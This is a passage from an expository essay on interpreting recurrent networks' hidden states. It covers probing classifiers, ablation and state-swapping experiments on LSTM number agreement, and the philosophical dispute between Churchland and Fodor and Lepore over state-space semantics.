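Plots of the individual units gave some clues. Two units changed sharply whenever the cumulative strategy would have switched from adding to subtracting, but one of them had almost no effect on the output. Plots like this are hard to turn into firm conclusions, and they miss anything that the network spreads over many units. The researchers therefore trained a diagnostic classifier, a separate model that predicts a chosen quantity from the hidden states:

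1. Write down the value that the hypothesis gives for every step of every sequence.
2. Run the network and save its hidden states.
3. Train a simple model, usually linear, to predict the values from the states.
4. Test it on new sequences, and compare the results for different hypotheses.

On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predicted values correlated at 0.95 with the running total of the cumulative strategy and at 0.52 with the results of the recursive one. This is strong evidence against a fully recursive calculation with an easily readable stack of results. But the predicted totals changed gradually instead of jumping as the cumulative strategy's do, and they were poor for expressions whose brackets all close at the end.

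The running total is also a good guess at the final answer, since the remaining numbers average about zero. The network's own readout may therefore produce something close to the running total at every step. If the classifier's weights point in nearly the same direction as the readout's, that would link the decoded total to the output, which the classifier's high accuracy alone cannot do.

### Decodable information that the network ignores

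In the four-state example, a classifier can read the sign of the first activation with perfect accuracy, although the output never depends on that sign. The easy feature in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues is an example of the same problem in untrained networks.

A powerful classifier makes the problem worse because it can do the computation itself. If the hidden states preserve X and Y, a nonlinear classifier can learn their XOR even if the network never computes it. Hupkes and her co-authors used a linear model for this reason, and warned that a more complex one might infer features that the network does not use.

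Even a linear classifier can overfit. With 650 hidden units, it can usually separate 651 states into two groups under any labeling. Testing it on new sentences reveals overfitting, but not whether the network uses a feature that the classifier correctly found. To find that out, one has to change the hidden state and observe the effect.

### Three ways to change a hidden state

Let v be a direction of length 1 in the state space, such as the axis of a single unit, a principal component or the direction a classifier found. The table shows three interventions on the state (3, 0.3) from the opening example. The swap takes its values from the state (−3, −0.3).

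| Intervention | New state | Along the first axis | Along the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction | h − v vᵀ(h − h̄) | (0, 0.3), same output | (3, 0), output undefined |
| Move by −1 | h − v | (2, 0.3), same output | (3, −0.7), output reversed |
| Swap with state g | h + v vᵀ(g − h) | (−3, 0.3), same output | (3, −0.3), output reversed |

Researchers often remove, or ablate, a unit by setting it to zero instead of its average. This can break a network even if the unit carries no information. Suppose that one unit is always 1, another is 0.5 or 1.5, and the output is the sign of the second minus the first. Setting the constant unit to zero makes the output always positive, so accuracy drops to 50 per cent, while setting it to its average changes nothing. Ablation can also miss a unit that matters, because another unit may hold the same information.

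Swapping states between two runs tests more precisely what information a direction carries. One could run Elman's network on "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" and copy the value of component 2 from the plural run into the singular one. If the predicted verb then changes from "chases" to "chase", the component carries the subject's number to the verb.

Copying the entire hidden state of a simple recurrent network would not show which part of the state carries the information. The state contains everything the network retains of the earlier words, so the network must continue exactly as it would have in the plural sentence. (The same is true of an LSTM if one copies both the hidden and cell states of every layer.) Swapping only part of the state can locate the information, but it can also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so a strange result may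 reflect the unusual state rather than the feature.

### Correcting an LSTM's grammar

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used a diagnostic classifier both to read a network's hidden states and to change them. They studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They tested whether the model gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong form when several words, often including other nouns, separated the verb from its subject.

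Researchers trained a separate classifier at each position in a sentence to predict the subject's number from the network's hidden state, then tested it at all the other positions. A classifier trained at the subject worked poorly a few words later, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb transferred well to each other. The network therefore changed how it stored number after reading the subject. In sentences where it later chose the wrong verb, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any noun with a different number had appeared.

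The researchers then paused the model just after the subject, moved its hidden and cell states slightly in the direction that made the classifier's answer more correct, and ran it on the rest of the sentence. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the change, the score of "suggests" barely moved, from −5.75 to −5.69, but that of "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44.

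Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect large, but there were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the increase was three more correct answers on those and 18 more on the 369 nonsense sentences. The result is good evidence that the classifier found something that influences the verb, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Pushing the states towards the wrong grammatical number should lower accuracy, and a push of the same length in a random direction should have little effect.

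### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of grammar and number. Two units in the second layer stood out. Removing unit 776 affected sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 affected those with singular subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs; guessing would give 50.

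| Sentence beginning | Unit removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars | 988 | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 776 | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 988 | 91.2 | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 776 | 99.2 | 63.7 |
| the boys near the cars | 776 | 99.0 | 78.3 |
| the boys near Pat | 776 | 68.9 | 39.9 |

Removing any single unit had little effect on simpler sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Lakretz and his co-authors therefore looked for information about number in the rest of the network. A linear classifier could still read the subject's number for several words from the cells other than the two number units. When a second noun with a different number appeared, the classifier's predictions reversed, because these cells followed the latest noun. Ten such units had output weights that distinguished singular from plural verbs.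 Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the simpler sentences more than removing ten random units did.

Decoding and ablation complement each other here. Decoding alone would have shown that grammatical number was encoded in many places, but not which of them mattered for distant verbs. Ablating units one by one identified the two that mattered most for those verbs but missed the shared code for short distances.

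A similarity map would probably have missed the two units. If all 650 units in the second layer varied equally, each would account for only 0.15 per cent of the variance. Rotating the state space also leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so no analysis of those distances alone could show that grammatical number was concentrated in single units.

An LSTM's gates explain how the units keep the information. For a single cell,

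C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t C̃_t

where f_t is the forget gate, i_t is the input gate and C̃_t is the new value on offer. When the subject has the right number for the unit, the input gate opens and the cell stores it. Between subject and verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate mostly near 0, so the nouns in between hardly change the cell.

Lakretz and his co-authors also found a possible controller, unit 1150. Its activity rose from the subject to the verb and dropped immediately afterwards, even when another verb came between them. Compared with other units, it had exceptionally strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights to their input gates. This fits the idea that it signals when to keep the number.

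The evidence for this controller, unit 1150, is less direct than for the number units. When the researchers removed it together with other units that tracked syntax, the network got worse at agreement across an intervening noun. But units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal alone consistently reduced accuracy to about chance. Other units may therefore help to control the gates. Changing only unit 1150 and measuring the gates would show how much they depend on it.

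The main findings also held in versions of the model with different random initializations. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020) supports them with a different method, which traces the influence of the subject's grammatical number through the gates. In various contexts, this influence ran mainly along a single path.

### Same outputs, different distances

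Interventions have also helped with newer recurrent networks. For example, Torre and colleagues silenced the units that start transitions in networks that imitated a hidden Markov model.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, show how much can remain hidden when one only observes a network. They analysed linear recurrent networks whose recurrent weights form the simplest kind of matrix, the product of two vectors u and v. With an input vector m, every hidden state has the form

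h = κ_m m + κ_u u

so two numbers, κ_m and κ_u, describe it completely. Apart from scaling, the outputs depend only on how far v and the readout vector z line up with m and u. The lengths of m and u, and the angle between them, have no separate effect on the outputs.

The distances between hidden states do depend on those lengths and that angle. If two states differ by a in κ_m and by b in κ_u, then

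d² = a² ‖m‖² + 2ab (m · u) + b² ‖u‖²

If m and u are at right angles and both have length 1, a state that differs from a given state by 1 in κ_u is nearer to it than one that differs by 1.5 in κ_m. If we then double u and adjust v and z to compensate, the distances become 2 and 1.5. The second state is now the nearest neighbour, even though the network's outputs are unchanged for every input.

Ger and Barak compared two networks that differed in this way. Their outputs and the coordinates κ_m and κ_u were identical, and adding noise to the inputs did not distinguish them. But when training resumed, only one network's error stayed on a plateau for a while. Pushing the hidden state directly could also distinguish such networks, since a push of length 1 along u changes κ_u by 1 if u has length 1 and by 0.5 if u has length 2. The theory is exact only for linear networks, but it shows that in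 those networks behaviour does not determine the similarity space.

### What each result allows one to say

Take the claim that a recurrent network stores the number of a subject and uses it to choose the verb. Each kind of evidence supports a different part of it:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural sentences form separate groups on a map, and do not in untrained networks | Training has made number a large difference between states | Whether the verb depends on it |
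| The map shows no such groups | Number is not prominent in this view | Whether a small difference decides the verb |
| A linear classifier finds number in new sentences | The states contain it in a simple form | Whether the network reads it |
| Removing a direction damages agreement, while random removals of the same size do not | The network needs that direction for these sentences | Whether the direction carries number or supports something else |
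| Swapping one direction between sentences changes the verb to match the other subject | The direction carries information that sets the verb's number | Whether other directions do so as well |

Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern of activity a representation of something if one can reliably decode it and if changing it alters behaviour as expected. This standard is sensible but doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. Researchers usually choose what to change from a map, a regression or a set of clusters, so they don't test features that those methods miss. A large change along one direction can also overwhelm the effects of the others and make that direction look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues propose describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible and checking whether the known features account for all of it. If the easy feature in their network were the only one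 known, the network's correct answers about the hard feature would show that something was missing.

Even a successful swap doesn't show that the network follows a rule of grammar. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* makes this point about the subject's influence on the verb, which could come from a general rule or a statistical shortcut. A network that carried forward the number of the first noun would pass the swap test on every sentence beginning "the boy near the cars", but it would fail on "near the cars the boy greets the guy", where the first noun is not the subject.

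## Whether a place in the similarity space is a meaning

Copying a hidden state's component along one direction from a plural sentence into a singular one can show that the direction carries the subject's number. Claiming that the state means "plural", or that the state after "boy" means "boy", goes further, and philosophers have argued about this step since the late 1980s. Paul Churchland held that a state gets its meaning from its position relative to other states, so a good map of a network's states would also be a map of its concepts. The debate is mostly about feedforward networks, but the arguments concern points and distances, so they apply to recurrent networks too.

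### Churchland's state-space semantics

In Churchland's early examples, each axis of the activation space had its own meaning, as Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks*. For example, each axis of a colour space stood for a range of wavelengths, and the content of a colour was its position along all the axes.

Churchland discussed two trained networks. NETtalk's hidden states separated vowels from consonants. Garrison Cottrell's network recognised faces after learning from 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. Its hidden states separated faces from other scenes, then men from women, then one person from another. The images that most strongly activated single hidden units looked like whole blurred faces, so the axes of the space, one for each unit, did not stand for familiar features such as the width of a nose.

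Churchland took the average state in each region as a prototype. He interpreted a state near the male prototype as representing a typical male face, and a state midway between the male and female prototypes as representing a face of ambiguous gender. The distances between prototypes showed which categories the network represented as similar.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several facts that this theory could explain: people largely agree about which things are similar, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others. Churchland wanted to explain much more than word meaning. McCauley, in *Brainwork*, a review of Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, notes that many of the book's accounts of knowledge, explanation and conceptual change rest on this model of prototypes.

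### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore named the theory "state-space semantics" and attacked it in a book of 1992. Churchland hoped to replace sameness of meaning, which is notoriously hard to define, with similarity of meaning. Their main argument is that he could not do without sameness:

1. Two people's concepts are similar only if they have similar positions in the same space.
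2. Two people have the same space only if its dimensions stand for the same properties.
3. So we can't say that two concepts are similar until we can say that two dimensions have the same meaning.

The choice of dimensions matters. If we replace nose width with the person's weight in a space of faces, faces at neighbouring points no longer look alike.

A second argument, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) restate in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, concerns where the dimensions get their meaning. We learn something about the concept APPLE by placing it high on a dimension of redness only if that dimension already means redness. We could locate redness in another space, but the dimensions of that space would need a meaning too. Redness could instead get its meaning from a causal connection with red things, but then DOG could get its meaning from a causal connection with dogs, and its position in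 a space would be unnecessary.

Fodor and Lepore's third argument concerns incidental knowledge. Suppose you know that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. Everyone knows some facts that others don't, so no two people have the same space, and by the first argument none of their concepts are similar. To avoid this, Churchland would have to separate the facts that belong to a concept's meaning from those that are merely true. Fodor and Lepore think no such distinction exists.

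The third argument depends on the first. If we can compare positions in spaces with different dimensions, one extra fact about Nebraska may make only a small difference.

### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell accepted that a state's meaning depends on its relations to other states, but denied that two networks' dimensions must match. On their account, points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own networks. They measured this by correlating the Euclidean distances between points in one network with those in the other, as in representational similarity analysis.

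They tested it on feedforward networks that learned to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The networks received the samples in four different forms, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to species with different senses:

| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | the light reflected at 12 wavelengths, as numbers from 0 to 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same 12 values as eight-digit binary numbers |
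| Gaussian | 60 | each of the 12 values as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the three digits of the sample's position in the list |

For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. They computed all 196,251 distances between each network's hidden states and correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were all above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 for networks with different encodings, except that correlations involving the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

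Some of this agreement was already present in the inputs. The distances between samples in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and both had a correlation of about 0.6 with the binary encoding. The sequential encoding is the better test, because its distances were almost unrelated to the others. But the samples were sorted by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, so a sample's position largely indicated its colour.

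Laakso and Cottrell's fuller 2000 paper also compared networks of different sizes. Townsend reports that networks with between three and ten hidden units had correlations of about 0.9 with each other, but only about 0.3 with the inputs. Ten networks with five hidden units and different starting weights had correlations of 0.93 for each encoding. He repeated all the experiments and got similar results.

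### How much the shared labels contribute

All these networks learned the same five labels, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose two networks, each with three hidden units, have five tight clusters, one for each colour, at random corners of the state space. The distances between samples in one network would have an average correlation of about 0.8 with those in the other, even though the two arrangements of colours are unrelated, because both networks put samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours far apart.

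Townsend found this pattern in networks that recognised faces. He trained them on two collections of photographs, CAFE with ten people and Yale with 15, and made two comparisons. One used the states for all the photographs, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. The other used only the average state for each person, which corresponds to Churchland's prototype:

| Networks | Correlation over all states | Correlation over prototypes |
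|---|---|---|
| CAFE, 80 hidden units | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Yale, 80 hidden units | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| CAFE, 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Yale, 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks matched in which photographs they treated as the same person, but hardly at all in which people they treated as alike. On Churchland's theory they would have different concepts of these people, although Laakso and Cottrell's measure rates the networks as similar. The comparison isn't quite fair to the smaller networks, because they differed in size while the larger ones all had 80 units. Still, it shows that a high overall correlation is not enough to establish that networks have the same concepts in Churchland's sense.

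The theory works better for colour. Townsend's colour networks arranged colours consistently and in a way that matched human judgements of which colours are alike. Different networks can therefore learn the same relations between categories, at least when those relations are clear in the data, but one has to measure this separately from whether they assign the same labels.

### Two kinds of dimension

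Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's result a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied that it answered a different question. They had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. The dimensions in that question stand for properties, but Laakso and Cottrell's dimensions are hidden units. At best, Laakso and Cottrell's method explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, and it takes a further argument to show that similar brain states have similar meanings.

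They illustrate the gap with the concept ROCK. Two people might agree exactly on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them might also have a dimension for animacy and think rocks are livelier than turtles. Their concepts match on the three shared dimensions, yet few of us would call them similar.

This is a good objection to Churchland, who had suggested comparing networks within a shared subspace. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell, who used distances in the full space. A large difference in animacy would move ROCK away from its neighbours and lower the correlation, while a trivial difference would barely change it. If two concepts are 5 apart and an extra fact moves one of them by 1 along a new axis, the distance between them rises only to 5.10, and distances that don't involve the moved concept stay the same.

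But the calculation assumes that a fact matters to a concept in proportion to how far it moves the state. Fodor and Lepore ask what justifies any such weighting. One person may think being well read matters for philosophers but not engineers, and another may think the reverse. Distances supply a weighting, but the experiments with easy and hard features showed that a network can depend on a feature that hardly moves its state.

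Two systems can also have the same distances between their representations but represent different things. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives the example of two people who place "dog" at the same point, low on one dimension and in the middle of another. One person's dimensions are size and speed, and the other's are usefulness and furriness. The single-pixel networks of Dujmović and colleagues show that this can happen in practice.

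### Whether similarity could replace sameness

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be useful even if someone could measure it. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on his deathbed is similar, but it doesn't make the sentence true. Similarity doesn't help explain behaviour either. A person who wants a diamond and knows where to get an imitation has no reason to go there, however similar the two stones are.

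The argument about compositionality applies directly to recurrent networks. Most theories explain how people understand new sentences by assuming that a word contributes the same meaning to each of them. "Brown" must mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat". In Elman's networks, the state after "boy" depends on the words before it, so no single point can be the meaning of "boy". A defender could treat the whole region containing these states as the meaning. The region is constant, but the defender would still have to explain how it combines with the regions of other words to give the meaning of a sentence. Elman himself thought that words have no fixed representation at all. If he was right, the assumption that a word contributes the same meaning to every sentence may be wrong.

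### Churchland's later position

By 1998 Churchland had given up axes with meanings of their own. He now imagined lines connecting the prototypes to form a solid, and counted two networks as having similar concepts if their solids had similar shapes. Townsend gives the measure he proposed:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Here AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network, A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other, and the average runs over all pairs. The two toy networks whose distances had a correlation of 0.99 score 0.98 on this measure. But doubling every distance in one of two identical networks would lower the score from 1 to 0.67, even though the shape would be the same. Laakso and Cottrell's correlation would stay at 1. Churchland used their method for the empirical comparison.

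Using either measure requires knowing which points correspond. Laakso and Cottrell could match the points because they knew which colour sample had produced each state. Churchland thought that the shapes alone would usually be enough, because two irregular solids generally fit together in only one way. This works for the four toy words, whose six distances are all different, but not for five equally distant prototypes. Those can be matched in 120 ways, so the distances alone couldn't distinguish red from blue.

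*Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in activation spaces that matter to how the system works. Trajectories suit recurrent networks well, since embedded clauses in Elman's network appeared as repeated shapes in the path of the state. Churchland also came to treat the whole space as a map whose arrangement reflects similarities in the world. This gives the states something to be about, but the same arrangement can fit several parts of the world.

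### Words that refer to nothing

Elman was cautious about what his clusters meant. He said that his network did not know the content of its categories, because it had no information to ground them in the real world. A category is grounded if something connects it to the things it is about, the way eyesight connects the word "dog" to dogs.

Better clustering would not show what the words refer to. Suppose another community uses Elman's 29 words in exactly the same sentences, but to describe moves in a board game, where "dragon" is a piece and "eat" is a way of capturing. A network trained on their sentences from the same starting weights as Elman's would have identical hidden states, so the similarity space can't determine whether "dragon" refers to a monster or a game piece. It might still capture part of the word's meaning, such as its role among the other words.

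A related problem is that networks can have similar hidden states while responding to different things. Laakso and Cottrell's sequential networks received only each colour sample's number in a list, yet their hidden states resembled those of the real-valued networks, which received information about light. If someone shuffled and renumbered the list, the sequential networks would misname many samples, but the real-valued networks would be unaffected because they responded to colour itself.

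One could combine the two ideas, so that a state's causal connections determine what it refers to and its position determines how the system treats it. Fodor and Lepore would ask why the position should then count as part of the meaning. A possible answer is that the position explains things the causal connections do not, such as why a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin.

### Clusters as explanations

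Programmers usually start with a theory of the task and write a program that follows it. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed out that researchers who train networks work in the opposite order. They first train a network to perform the task and then look for an account of how it does so, often with cluster analysis. Such an account may only redescribe what the network does. The weights and activations determine every output, and the tree that cluster analysis produces plays no part in the computation.

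A cluster can still explain why hundreds of different states lead to the same answer, which the individual activations do not. It can also be used to predict answers, since a new input whose state falls inside the cluster for red should get the answer "red". These predictions can fail, as they did for the misplaced words in Bullinaria's tree. A cluster therefore needs testing on new inputs, and preferably also by moving states into or out of it, before it counts as an explanation.

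Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, defends the stronger claim that networks have representations. He urges researchers to specify the vehicles of content, meaning the things that carry it, and proposes that these are clusters. As Townsend summarises the theory, a cluster's content is the category most strongly associated with it, and a single pattern of activation has no separate content. The theory avoids giving every state a slightly different meaning, and it allows networks of different sizes to share contents.

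Clusters don't always match outputs, however. On Shea's theory, the air-travel network's distinct cluster of questions about flight numbers could represent flight numbers, even though the network mostly failed to use it that way. A proposal by Azhar, which Townsend also discusses, would treat the case differently because it assigns content to the whole region of activations that would produce a given output. The readout therefore determines the region's boundaries, and the region represents the kind of input about which it carries the most information.

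If clusters carry content, they also bear on an old dispute about how people learn concepts. Fodor believed that people can acquire a concept only by testing hypotheses stated in concepts they already have. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* uses connectionism to reject an assumption behind the dispute, that the contents of earlier representations must explain how a new one develops. A cluster that forms through many small changes in the weights would be a counterexample to that assumption. Elman's noun cluster would be one only if training had produced it, which his experiment did not establish.

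### What experiments can settle

Experiments have found that some networks develop the same distances as each other and others do not. The distances matched across Townsend's colour networks but mostly did not across his small face networks. In the 2019 study of universality, the distances in recurrent networks differed by architecture.

The objection about incidental knowledge is also partly empirical. One could train two networks on the same sentences, give one extra sentences about Guadalajara, and compare the distances among the words they share. Pairs of networks that differ only in their starting weights would provide a baseline. If the extra sentences lowered the correlation between the two sets of distances no more than different starting weights did, incidental knowledge would be a minor source of difference between such networks.

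No correlation could show that similar distances amount to similar meanings, because that is the step Fodor and Lepore reject. Their points about truth, desire and the board game would still hold even if every network had exactly the same distances. Experiments can test a theory of content only if the theory specifies what carries the content. Shea's theory does, and a network would count against it if the network performed its task reliably on new inputs but its states formed no clusters that matched the categories.
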